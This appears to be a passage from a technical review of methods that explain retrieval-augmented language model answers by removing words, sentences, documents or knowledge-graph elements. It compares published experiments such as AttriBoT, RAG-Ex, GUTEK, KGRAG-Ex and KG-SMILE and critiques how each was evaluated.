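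C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the margin was small on SQuAD, the only question-answering task. Leave-one-out came close to C-LIME on SQuAD with about a tenth of the model calls. C-LIME and PartitionSHAP differ in both units and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much the choice of units contributed.

In the human evaluation, 56.2% of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company preferred explanations that mixed sentences and phrases, and 43.8% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants, who could judge only how convincing the explanations looked, also found those based on text similarity more faithful than those based on log-probabilities, although log-probabilities had performed well across the automatic tests.

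### What a coarse search can miss

Like the repeated documents in the previous section, two paragraphs that both contain the decisive sentence can each have a low score, so a coarse search can skip them both. The correlation of 0.97 does not rule this out, because each copy of the sentence also scores close to zero and the paragraph and sentence scores therefore agree.

If AttriBoT keeps one copy and discards the other, the opposite problem arises. The remaining sentence becomes the only statement of the fact in the shortened prompt, so in the earlier example of a fact stated twice, its score would rise from 0.02 to 0.78. MExGen keeps the other copy in the prompt, so the score does not jump, but when it divides one of the sentences into words, those words are also likely to score close to zero.

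A search can also miss sentences that leave-one-out would have found. Suppose a paragraph contains one sentence that supports the answer and one that is misleading. The answer has a probability of 0.50 with both sentences, 0.90 with only the supporting one, 0.10 with only the misleading one, and 0.45 with neither, because the model partly learned the fact in training. Leave-one-out gives the supporting sentence a score of 0.40 and the misleading one −0.40, but the whole paragraph scores only 0.05, so the search may never divide it.

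Keeping more units reduces these risks but requires more model calls. For questions that depend on a small part of the context, Liu and colleagues advise keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences.

### Making each call cheaper

AttriBoT also reduces the computation needed for each call. Most language models process a prompt from left to right, and their intermediate results for a token depend only on the text up to that token. When AttriBoT removes the sixth of ten paragraphs, it can therefore reuse the stored results for the first five and recompute only what follows. This saves half of the computation in theory and gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

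Using a smaller model of the same family as a proxy saves more. The large model writes the response, and the proxy measures how much less probable that response becomes after each removal. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. Proxies from other families worked somewhat less well.

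A small proxy model may need a passage for a fact that the large model learned in training, which would make the passage look more important than it was for the large model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) found that ContextCite and AttriBoT gave unreliable scores for facts the model had learned in training, even without a proxy.

The proxy can also act as a filter, so that the large model rescores only the units the proxy ranks highest. When the 8-billion-parameter model was used to select ten units, it retained 85% of those that the large model scored exceptionally high.

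Combining these techniques made AttriBoT more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. Scoring a response could take about a thirtieth of the time it took to generate. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But they measured accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out scores, which puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because ContextCite estimates an average over many selections.

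### Estimating all leave-one-out scores with a guaranteed error

The methods above have experimental support but no proven guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove such a guarantee for leave-one-out scores, even when the units are single tokens. With 99% probability, their algorithm estimates all the scores to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls. This number doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs no more calls than one of 10,000 for the same accuracy, although each call takes longer.

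The algorithm treats removal as gradual. Each token has a setting between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which controls how much the model can attend to it. A standard gradient computation estimates how a small change in each setting would affect the score of the response. This is a first approximation to full removal, because the effect of a token can change as its setting moves. To estimate the correction, the algorithm changes all the settings together in a random direction and measures how the gradient changes. Each probe gives a rough correction for every token at once, and the algorithm averages several probes after discarding extreme values. It then removes the tokens with the least certain estimates one by one and measures the resulting scores exactly.

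The guarantee depends on a stability condition. Let *T*⁽ʳ⁾ contain the terms of order *r* in the Taylor expansion of the score around the full prompt. These describe effects that involve up to *r* tokens together. The condition is

‖*T*⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(*B*)/*B*ʳ for every *B* > 0 and every *r* ≥ 1,

where ‖*T*⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared terms, and α(*B*) must not grow with the length of the prompt. In plain words, higher-order effects must fade quickly, and the overall size of the effects must stay limited however long the prompt is. Only a few tokens can then have large individual effects.

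Liaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor. When there are at least 1/ε tokens, any algorithm with the same kind of access needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls, or one call per token if that is fewer. The bound applies to leave-one-out scores, so an accurate estimate for a fact that appears twice would still be almost zero.

The algorithm needs access to the model's gradients and higher derivatives, and control over its attention, so it can't be used with models available only through a text interface. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

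The only test so far is small. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a coating turns when heated, which only the seventh passage states. They measured that passage's effect directly and used the algorithm for the other eleven. The estimated size of the Taylor terms fell over the four orders they examined. This is consistent with stability, but only for changes that keep the seventh passage. They call the experiments a proof of concept and note that, with twelve passages, removing each one in turn may be faster.

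## Experiments that remove words, sentences and documents

Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024) presented *RAG-Ex*, an early system that explains a RAG generator by changing its prompt and comparing the answers. They tested it on English and German questions. Users can split the prompt into words or sentences, and the system can change each unit in six ways, one of which is to remove it.

### Six ways to change a unit

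The code page for *RAG-Ex* describes what each change does to a sentence. The table applies all six changes to "Ida Lund grew up in Bergen," the sentence that answers the bridge question. The altered versions are invented.

| Change | Altered sentence | Is the city still in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the sentence out | (nothing) | No |
| Insert random words in and around it | "Lamp Ida Lund grew river up in Bergen." | Yes |
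| Replace its entities with random words | "Kettle grew up in pencil." | No, but a new word stands in its place |
| Reorder it | "Bergen up Lund in grew Ida." | Yes |
| Replace words with antonyms, if they have any | "Ida Lund shrank up in Bergen." | Yes |
| Replace words with synonyms | "Ida Lund developed up in Bergen." | Yes |

Whatever the change, the unit's score reflects how much the new answer differs from the original, and the user picks one of four measures. One compares embeddings, one counts the word edits needed to turn one answer into the other, one counts the short word sequences that both answers share, and one resembles the edit count but treats answers as more similar if they begin the same way. Both edit-based measures, like embeddings, can hide an error, because answers that name different cities may differ by only one word.

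Ni and colleagues report in their survey that removing one token at a time identified the critical tokens better than the other five changes. The test compared the highest-scoring tokens with the sentence containing the correct answer, or with the question. Sudhi and colleagues also write, in the 2025 paper that extends the system to retrievers, that plain removal gave the most intuitive explanations.

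Both results compare explanations with where a person would expect to find the evidence, so they don't establish that removal is more faithful. The table does suggest why removal worked better. Four of the other changes leave "Bergen" in the prompt, so the generator may still answer correctly, in which case an essential sentence gets a low score. Replacing the entities removes the city, but the generator may repeat the random word that replaced it, so the score partly reflects the new word.

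Papers also use the name "leave-one-token-out" inconsistently. Ni and colleagues describe it as removing tokens, while *TempPerturb-Eval* (2025) describes it as removing individual sentences. The software can do either, so anyone comparing published RAG-Ex results has to check whether each experiment removed tokens or sentences.

### What agreement with users shows

The 2025 version explains the retriever in terms of words and the generator in terms of sentences. Sudhi and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing the retriever word by word ignores how embedding models are trained. These models learn from running text and compute one vector for a whole passage, so deleting a word can also change how the model represents the words around it.

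The evaluation compared the explanations with the units that users marked as significant for the retrieval or the answer. The generator explanations reached an F1 score of 76.9%. F1 combines the share of highlighted units that users had marked with the share of marked units that the explanation highlighted. The retriever explanations were 64.7% complete. The gap between the two percentages is weak evidence of how words compare with sentences, because the components and the measures also differ.

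Users also rated the generator explanations 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internals. The 2024 paper describes RAG-Ex as performing almost on a par with such methods. In 2025, Sudhi and colleagues acknowledged the gap in ratings but still recommended removing evidence because it also works with proprietary models.

These figures all measure plausibility, like the practitioners' judgements of MExGen's explanations. Users cannot see the computation that produced the answer, so even their "correctness" ratings measure how right the explanation looks.

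Models also answered correctly more often when the explanations highlighted the question and the part of the context likely to contain the answer. Sudhi and colleagues infer that a model is more likely to answer correctly when it uses the relevant text. They may be right, but easy questions could produce the same pattern. If one sentence states the answer plainly, the model will usually get it right, and removing that sentence will usually have a large effect. Comparing questions of equal difficulty would help separate the two possibilities.

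### Removing and reordering whole documents

RAGE, a system by Rorseth and colleagues (2024), removes and reorders whole documents. It looks for a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change to the context that makes the model answer differently. For example, it might find that the model would have answered "Malmö" instead of "Bergen" without documents 2 and 5.

RAGE tries combinations, so it can find such a pair even when the two documents repeat the same fact, which leave-one-out would miss. Unlike removal, reordering keeps all the evidence in the prompt, so a changed answer shows that the model's use of a document depends on the document's position.

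The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of documents. Ten documents allow 1,023 ways to remove one or more, and about 3.6 million orders. According to Ni and colleagues, RAGE prunes its search to reduce this number, and Rorseth and colleagues demonstrated it on three use cases. Such demonstrations show what the explanations look like, but they don't measure how often a pruned search misses a smaller change. Like any flip test, the search also misses documents whose removal makes the answer less probable without changing it.

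### The case against words

The fullest argument against removing words comes from *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), which studied classifiers that use BERT, a language model from an earlier generation (2018) that turns a text into a vector. It argues that the shortened texts no longer resemble normal text and that there are too many combinations of words to explore.

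They illustrate the first objection with an imaginary classifier that judges the sentiment of any natural text perfectly but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Removing "was" from "The food was nice." would reverse the prediction. An explanation based on that removal would call "was" important, although the verb doesn't explain how the classifier treats real reviews.

One experiment measured how far removal moves a text from normal text, using BERT vectors for 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It removed either one random sentence or the same number of words scattered through the passage. The altered texts were compared with the originals by Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to move one set of vectors onto the other, where effort is the amount moved multiplied by the distance. The distance from the originals was 8.6 for texts with scattered words removed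 and 4.1 for texts with a sentence removed.

This comparison is harsher than a leave-one-out test of words. The passages averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, so the experiment deleted about 27 words from a typical passage, enough to damage nearly every sentence. Rychener and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a milder test that removed only five words. A second classifier predicted from the vectors whether a text had been altered. When a sentence had been removed, the classifier did little better than guessing with most of the language models they tried. It detected missing words much more often, whether the texts were Wikipedia passages, newspaper articles, Amazon reviews or Reddit comments. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was an exception, because the classifier could also detect many of the missing sentences from its vectors.

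The second objection is that words can be selected in too many ways to sample well. An average passage allows about 34 selections of sentences but 2.8 × 10⁴¹ selections of words, so twenty samples can cover 58% of the sentence selections but practically none of the word selections.

Rychener and colleagues then compared sentence-level and word-level explanations. Their method, GUTEK, removes sentences, starting with the smallest removals, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results. LIME, a widely used method, fits a similar model after removing random words. The classifier had to decide whether a passage could answer a question, and the sentence containing the answer counted as the correct explanation. To get sentence scores from LIME, they summed its word scores within each sentence. The table gives the results for two classifiers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.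 Overlap measures how well the chosen sentences match the answer sentence, and the rank score is higher when that sentence ranks near the top.

| Method and number of samples | Overlap, first classifier | Rank score, first classifier | Overlap, second classifier | Rank score, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, 10 | 88.55 | 90.75 | 90.53 | 92.37 |
| LIME, 10 | 37.70 | 50.29 | 38.47 | 50.83 |
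| LIME, 100 | 58.04 | 66.50 | 69.90 | 75.98 |

The margin is large, but the test favours sentences in two ways. Its correct answer is a whole sentence, so finding the right word inside one earns no credit. It also adds up word scores, and the sum can differ from the sentence's own score.

The small number of samples hurts LIME as well. Ten samples are enough to try every single removal in a five-sentence passage and some of the pairs, but not to determine separate weights for about 138 words. LIME's overlap improved by 20 to 31 points with 100 samples, but it still trailed GUTEK even with 1,000, which Rychener and colleagues tried on a random subset. The remaining gap may come from the unnatural texts or the summing of scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. On a third measure, which compares the answer sentence's score with the spread of the other scores, LIME was slightly ahead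 for the second classifier.

The benchmark avoids having people label the important text by hand, but it assumes that the classifier is reasonable and relies on the sentence containing the answer. The classifier may have relied on something else, such as names shared by the question and the passage, so it is unclear what the test established.

### Unnatural text and newer models

Removing text can create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the texts the model was trained on. This can happen both when researchers remove text to produce an explanation and when they test the explanation by deleting the top-ranked words. In both cases, the answer may change because the remaining text is strange, even if the deleted words carried no evidence.

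Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with Gemma-2b, a small model that generates text one token at a time, as RAG generators do. They tested two versions on short film reviews, one fine-tuned to label the reviews as positive or negative and the other trained to follow instructions in general. For each version, they set a threshold using the probability that the model assigned to the wording of 200 original reviews, so that 99% of them met it. A changed review that was less probable than this threshold counted as off-distribution.

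They used three explanation methods to choose which tokens to change, and altered between 10% and 50% of each review. The table gives the range across the three methods.

| Change to the selected tokens | Off-distribution, fine-tuned version | Off-distribution, instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Stop the model from attending to them | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
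| Put a placeholder in their place | 0–1.8% | 93.3–99.8% |
| Have another model write fluent replacements | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to stylistic features that don't affect the label. The finding matters for RAG because its generators are usually general instruction-following models. Unnatural text is still a problem for models newer than BERT, though the evidence against removing words may be old.

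The way tokens are changed also affects comparisons between explanation methods. For the fine-tuned version, methods ranked much the same on faithfulness however the tokens were changed. For the instruction-following version, the rankings agreed only among the three models that generated fluent replacements. When the test deleted tokens or used placeholders, a method's rank depended partly on how the text was removed.

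Fluent replacement also has a drawback, because it adds new content. The replacement models in this experiment were trained to write text that fits a different label. In the bridge passage, a similar model might replace "Bergen" with "Oslo". If the answer became "Oslo", the test would show that the generator follows the passage when the city is changed, but not what it would answer if the city were missing.

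The danger is probably smaller for long contexts than the percentages suggest. Deleting 10% to 50% of a short review changes it far more than leaving one word out of a 1,000-word context, which removes 0.1% of it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also tested only classification and left question answering to future work.

### Whether models agree on the important units

A more recent experiment compared deleting single words with deleting single sentences on the same questions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an explanation from an open model also holds for a closed one. They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a passage.

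For every prompt, they computed the log-odds of the answer, log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), and then each unit's removal score, which is its leave-one-out score on this scale. For each pair of models, they matched the scores of the same units and calculated the squared correlation, *r*², which is the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line relationship with the other model's scores accounts for. An *r*² of 1 would mean that this relationship predicts the scores perfectly, and 0 that it does not help at all.

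| Unit | Removals per model | Median *r*² for the answers | Median *r*² for the removal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 27,516 | .718 | .451 |
| Word | 10,000, sampled from 476,154 | .719 | .168 |

The models agreed on the answers about equally well in both rows, so the lower value for words comes from the removal scores. An *r*² of .451 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, and .168 to about 0.41.

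To judge the size of these values, Chlenski and colleagues estimated a floor and a ceiling. They shuffled the removal scores, which destroys the match between units, and still obtained an *r*² of .175. A shuffle across the whole data set would bring the value close to zero, so theirs must have preserved some structure that the models share. They also repeated the measurements five times and obtained a ceiling of at least .913, the agreement that random variation between runs would still allow. The value for sentences is well above the floor and the value for words is just below it, but the comparison for words is rough because the floor comes from the sentence experiment and could differ for words.

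Low agreement does not prove that word scores are wrong. Two models may depend on different words, and then each explanation could be faithful to its own model. Or most single words may hardly affect the answer, so that small accidental effects dominate the scores. Broken grammar could also disturb each model differently.

Measurements inside the open models fit more than one of these explanations. Chlenski and colleagues compared how much each removal changed the models' final internal representations, and how the direction of that change related to the direction separating "true" from "false". When words were removed instead of sentences, the median agreement between models fell from .843 to .538 on size and from .201 to .019 on direction. The models still agreed to some extent on which words caused larger changes, but hardly at all on whether those changes favoured "true" or "false".

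The results favour removing sentences, with reservations, when an open model is used to explain a closed one. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, that sentence was also the most influential passage sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% when choosing by word overlap. On the other two thirds of the questions, the match rate was only 47%.

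These results cover only questions with a fixed set of answers, and only models whose interfaces return probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not return probabilities. They expect free-form answers to need a different scoring function.

### When the scoring method changes the better unit

The advantage of sentences also depends on how a method calculates its scores. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements in long conversations between users, models and software tools back to the earlier turns they depend on. It then repeats the search from each of those turns that a model wrote, until it reaches something a user supplied. The method scores sentences or words, and each turn takes the highest score of any sentence or word in it.

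They compared the two units with three scoring methods. Average attention adds up how strongly the model attends to each unit while it writes the statement. AT2 does the same but gives each part of the attention mechanism a learned weight. AttnTrace measures attention repeatedly, each time with a random part of the context.

| Scoring method | Better unit | Difference in favour of that unit |
|---|---|---|
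| Average attention | Sentences | 0.16 in link accuracy on one set of conversations, 0.13 on the other |
| AT2 | Mostly sentences | 0.11 in link accuracy on one set, small and mixed on the other |
| AttnTrace | Words | 0.07 in link accuracy and 0.28 in original sources found on one set |

Link accuracy is the F1 score for the dependencies between turns. Tang and colleagues explain the first two rows by noting that attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words. Averaging over a sentence smooths out these peaks, but a single word can score high because of one. AttnTrace does better with words because it can include or exclude smaller pieces in each sample. However, using words requires many more model runs, which Tang and colleagues consider impractical for long conversations.

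This is weak evidence about removal. None of the three methods simply removes a unit and compares answers. The comparison also used only one model and 122 statements from 20 conversations, and language models produced the reference links. Chlenski and colleagues also found that attention to a sentence in one model explained well under 1% of the variation in another model's removal scores. Still, the result shows that a preference for sentences found with one method may not hold with another.

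Tang and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which does remove text, but only whole sentences. They blocked the model's attention to the sentences instead of deleting them. A typical conversation in the first set had 77 sentences, but the method used only 64 removals, so the surrogate model had fewer results than weights to estimate. ContextCite found about 40% of the original sources when applied once to the final statement, and about 84% when applied step by step through the intermediate turns.

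A shortage of removals only partly explains the low first figure, because the other scoring methods also improved when applied step by step. A later turn often restates information from an earlier one, and the final answer then depends on the restatement. A RAG system that summarises its documents before answering has the same problem if the summary stays in the prompt after a document is removed.

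### What words can show

None of these experiments tests the main advantage of removing words, which is that it can separate facts within a sentence. Despite their objections, Rychener and colleagues accept removing words from short texts such as tweets, where the words depend less on each other. Removing sentences is less informative when the text is very short. If the retrieved context is one sentence, removing it removes the whole context, and the score cannot show which part of the sentence mattered.

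They also found word explanations easier to take in at a glance. In a negative film review, LIME highlighted the word "worst", but GUTEK highlighted the whole sentence, which showed that the reviewer was complaining about the villain and not the screenplay. Longer units can suit longer texts for a similar reason, and Rychener and colleagues suggest using paragraphs when sentences depend strongly on one another.

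Rychener and colleagues point out that a search that moves from sentences to words can still produce unnatural text, because its last step deletes words. Even a fluent result can be misleading. If a passage states that Ida Lund "did not study in Oslo", deleting "not" leaves "did study in Oslo", which is nearly normal English but gives the generator a false statement. A change in the generator's answer then reflects both the false statement and the loss of the word.

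## Experiments that remove nodes, edges and paths

A knowledge graph stores each relation as a separate fact, so researchers can remove one relation without cutting words out of a sentence. Balanos and colleagues tried this in KGRAG-Ex, their system for multiple-choice medical questions, by removing parts of the path that connects the entities in a question.

### From a medical question to a path

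KGRAG-Ex builds its graph from StatPearls, a collection of medical reference articles. A language model extracts triples from chunks of the articles and labels each entity, for example as a disease or a medication. The system records which article and chunk each triple came from. The graph has 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges, so a node has about five edges on average.

A model picks out the entities in the question, and the system matches them to nodes. The system then finds the shortest path between these nodes, and a model rewrites the path as a paragraph for the generator. If no path connects the entities, the system uses ordinary text retrieval instead.

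Balanos and colleagues explain an answer by removing one element of the path and checking whether the system chooses a different option. The element can be a node, an edge or a sub-path (usually one triple).

The paragraphs are described as both context for the generator and a guide for retrieving documents. If a removal also changes which documents the system retrieves, the answer could change because of the missing fact or because of the new documents.

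### An answer that improved after a removal

Their worked example concerns a baby with underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The cause was too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which resulted from missing kidneys (renal agenesis). The question asks whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The system retrieved a path of two triples:

- First triple: (pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn)
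- Second triple: (persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn, has risk factor, oligohydramnios)

It answered "an association". The table shows what happened after three removals.

| Element removed | What remained of the path | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Node: persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn | Two triples, each with one entity missing | A sequence |
| Edge: has risk factor | The first triple, and the two entities of the second with no relation between them | A sequence |
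| Sub-path: the whole second triple | The first triple | An association |

"A sequence" is the medically correct answer because, in medicine, a sequence is a series of consequences that follow from a single cause. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the absence of both kidneys leads to too little amniotic fluid, which causes Potter sequence, including underdeveloped lungs. A StatPearls article notes that people use "Potter syndrome" and "Potter sequence" interchangeably, so "a syndrome" is an understandable mistake. Neither source supports "an association".

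The original answer was therefore wrong, and two of the removals corrected it. The explanation for users named persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn as the most important condition for answering the question. A user would probably take that as support for the answer, although the condition may have caused the error. The path does not include the missing kidneys and connects the other two conditions only as risk factors for a third, which may have made "an association" look right. Checking whether the answer changed cannot show whether the removed evidence was helpful or misleading.

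The example also shows that removing more does not always have a larger effect. Removing the edge deletes only the relation, while removing the sub-path also deletes that triple's mentions of both entities, yet only removing the edge changed the answer. Removing the edge leaves a broken statement, which may have affected the generator. The difference could also be chance, since Balanos and colleagues do not name the model or report repeated runs.

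According to a technical version of the explanation, removing persistent pulmonary hypertension changed the answer twice and removing oligohydramnios changed it once. These totals match the table if removing an edge counts towards both entities it connects. The one change counted for oligohydramnios would then come from a removal that left its name in the context.

### Which type of removal had the most impact

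Balanos and colleagues ran the test on questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and MMLU, a broader exam collection. For each case, they compared how often the three types of removal changed the answer and recorded which type had the most impact.

| Dataset | Cases | Sub-path had the most impact | Node had the most impact | Edge had the most impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
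| MedMCQA | 128 | 57 | 41 | 30 |
| MMLU | 37 | 23 | 6 | 8 |

Sub-paths would be expected to score highest in such a count because removing one takes out an edge and two entity mentions. Balanos and colleagues also expected this result. It shows only that larger removals tend to affect the answer more, not that sub-paths make better explanations. A fairer test would compare each removal with removing an equal amount of randomly chosen context.

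More surprisingly, removing a node or an edge, rather than a sub-path, had the most impact in 71 of the 128 MedMCQA cases. It is unclear whether nodes or edges matter more, since nodes came second on MedMCQA but last on MMLU, where they trailed edges by only two cases.

### Position, entity type and centrality

Removals near the start of the path were more likely to change the answer, for all three types of unit and on both datasets. Balanos and colleagues point out that the path starts and ends at entities that usually come from the question and are therefore important. But this doesn't explain why removals near the end of the path had no consistent effect. The start of the path probably also comes first in the generated paragraph, and the generator may give more weight to earlier text. Reversing the path and repeating the removals would test this.

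Removing an entity at either end of a path is also limited because the question may name the same entity. If the question names oligohydramnios, deleting it from the path leaves the word in the prompt. Only the nodes between the ends introduce entities that the question may not mention.

The answer changed most often when the removed node was a disease, symptom or body part. Diseases make up 31% of the graph's nodes and symptoms 18%, so both would probably rank high even if every removal had the same chance of changing the answer. This explains the result for body parts less well, because they make up only 12% of nodes, compared with 15% for treatments. However, the retrieved paths may contain a different mix of node types from the whole graph.

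Balanos and colleagues also examined how the influence of nodes and edges relates to their centrality. Within each path, they ranked nodes by degree (the number of edges a node has) and edges by betweenness (which reflects how many of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes pass through an edge). The influential nodes and edges were concentrated at the top and bottom of these rankings, though influential edges tended slightly towards high betweenness. The researchers concluded that both central hubs and rare, specific entities matter.

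How they rescaled the ranks could explain much of this pattern. They set the highest rank to 0 and the lowest to 1, whatever the length of the path. Every path therefore has a node at 0 and another at 1, but the middle ranks fall at 0.5 in a path of three nodes and at 0.33 and 0.67 in a path of four. A count of removals that changed the answer would peak at both ends even if all nodes were equally influential. The share of removals at each rank that changed the answer would be more informative.

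### Fewer calls than removing words

KGRAG-Ex needed far fewer model calls than RAG-Ex, which removed five tokens at a time in this comparison.

| Dataset | Calls, RAG-Ex | Calls, KGRAG-Ex | Tokens, RAG-Ex | Tokens, KGRAG-Ex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65 | 20 | 4,032 | 2,112 |
| MedMCQA | 61 | 19 | 3,661 | 2,181 |

KGRAG-Ex made less than a third as many calls as RAG-Ex, but used only 40% to 48% fewer tokens. The RAG-Ex figures are hard to interpret. On MMLU, it made about 65 calls, one for each five-token window, and used about 62 tokens per call. But 65 separate windows would cover 325 tokens of context, so either the windows overlapped heavily or the token count leaves out part of the prompt. If they overlapped, dividing the same text into separate windows would take only about 13 calls, fewer than KGRAG-Ex made.

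The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the graph, which requires a model to read every chunk. Balanos and colleagues used only part of the StatPearls corpus because of this cost.

They chose windows of five tokens after trying other sizes. Removing one or two tokens often had little effect on the output, while removing whole chunks or paragraphs sometimes had inconsistent effects. They give no figures for this, but it fits the earlier examples, where a generator could infer missing words and where paragraphs mixed helpful and misleading facts.

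### Scoring triples from random removals

KG-SMILE removes random sets of triples and fits a surrogate model to the results, much as ContextCite does with sentences. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5-turbo on a small diabetes graph taken from PrimeKGQA, a biomedical question set (*Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, 2025).

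For each explanation, the method makes 20 altered graphs and generates an answer from each one. It compares the embedding of each new answer with that of the original, usually by inverse Wasserstein distance, which is higher when the two are more alike. A weighted linear regression then estimates how much each part of the graph contributed to this similarity. The method uses the coefficients to colour a picture of the graph, with stronger colours for more influential nodes and edges.

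KG-SMILE's weights are meant to reflect how similar each altered graph is to the original. LIME, on which KG-SMILE builds, gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. However, KG-SMILE's published formula is exp(−*C*²/σ²), where *C* is the cosine similarity of the two graphs and σ is a scaling constant, which gives the most similar graphs the least weight. The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the software.

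The surrogate's almost perfect fit, with an *R*² of 1.00, is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of other removals, because the fit was measured on the same 20 removals that determined its coefficients. A linear model with at least as many coefficients as observations can fit almost any results exactly, and the reported squared errors of around 10⁻³¹ are no larger than a computer's rounding errors. Testing the surrogate's predictions would require removals that were not used to fit it.

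Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the highlighted nodes with nodes marked as critical for ten questions. They don't state who marked them. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked node scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average AUC was 0.878 when the model always chose its most probable token (temperature 0) and 0.744 when it sampled with more randomness (temperature 1).

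At temperature 0, the AUC was perfect for six questions, including simple ones such as what diabetic peripheral angiopathy is associated with. It was only 0.50 for two broader questions about neonatal diabetes. The entity whose triple contains the answer often appears in the question, so matching words between the question and the graph might do nearly as well, but the evaluation includes no such baseline. Agreement with the marked nodes measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

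A separate test of faithfulness correlated the AUC scores with GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on outside benchmarks. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.933 at temperature 0 and 0.070 at temperature 1, but its table gives 0.976 and 0.846. Even the higher figures would show only that explanations matched the marked nodes better where the model was more accurate, which could happen if simple questions made both the answers and the explanations easier to get right.

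To test stability, they added one triple to the graph and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations. At temperature 0, the overlap was 1.00 for nine of the ten added triples and 0.10 for the other. At temperature 1, it ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. They concluded that the lower temperature gives more stable explanations, but the average overlap was 0.91 at both temperatures. The conclusion would hold if the 0.10 were a misprint for 1.00.

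Another 2025 paper, *Explaining Fine Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals A Knowledge Graph Driven Framework*, looks for a small change to a graph that makes the output differ greatly in meaning. This resembles RAGE's search for the smallest set of documents to remove, but the method explains models fine-tuned for a particular field instead of RAG systems.

### Comparing a removal with a random one

Neither KGRAG-Ex nor KG-SMILE tests whether removing an influential element has more effect than removing an arbitrary one. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) includes this control in a study of agentic GraphRAG, in which a language model explores the graph step by step before answering. The study's main agent visited about twelve entities per question but cited only about two.

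The experiment removed different sets of entities and reran the agent on 25 questions that required several facts from Wikipedia and that the model couldn't answer from memory. The table gives the results for the main agent.

| Entities removed | Answers that changed | Correct answers out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19 |
| All cited entities | 76% | 9 |
| A random, uncited set of the same size | 31% | 21 |
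| Entities visited but not cited | 32% | 17 |
| Everything except the cited entities | 40% | 17 |

Removing the cited entities had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so disturbing the graph can't account for the whole drop in accuracy. But almost a third of the answers changed even after a random removal, though accuracy didn't fall. If KGRAG-Ex has similar background variation, some of the changes it attributes to a node or edge would have occurred anyway.

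Terrenzi and colleagues also argue that uncited entities influence the answers. Their evidence for the main agent is weak, because removing the visited but uncited entities changed about as many answers as the random removal, and correct answers fell only from 19 to 17. The effect was clearer in a version of the agent that had to validate its evidence before answering. Its correct answers fell from 20 to 7 when only its cited entities were left in the graph, and to 15 when the graph stayed intact but the agent could read only the texts attached to cited entities.

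These removals affect the agent's search as well as its final answer. An entity can matter because it leads the agent to the evidence, even if nothing about that entity supports the answer. After a removal, the agent can find a different route to the same fact, which makes the removed entity look less important.

### Edges near the question and edges near the answer

The finding that the start of the path matters most differs from the result of a larger study, *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). *MissDiag* removed up to 30% of the edges from the graphs supplied with 1,050 questions, and compared removing edges close to the entities in the question with removing edges close to the correct answer. The thirteen systems tested included trained graph models, agents and ordinary language models given a list of triples.

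Removing edges near the answer caused the largest drop for every system, between 10.3 and 21.3 points of F1. F1 here measures how well the system's answers match the correct ones. The table gives the drops for four of the systems. A negative value means performance improved.

| System | Random edges | Edges near the question | Edges near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, given triples as text | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
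| Llama-3.1-8B, given triples as text | 6.1 | −0.5 | 15.8 |
| ToG, an agent | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| NSM, a trained graph model | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |
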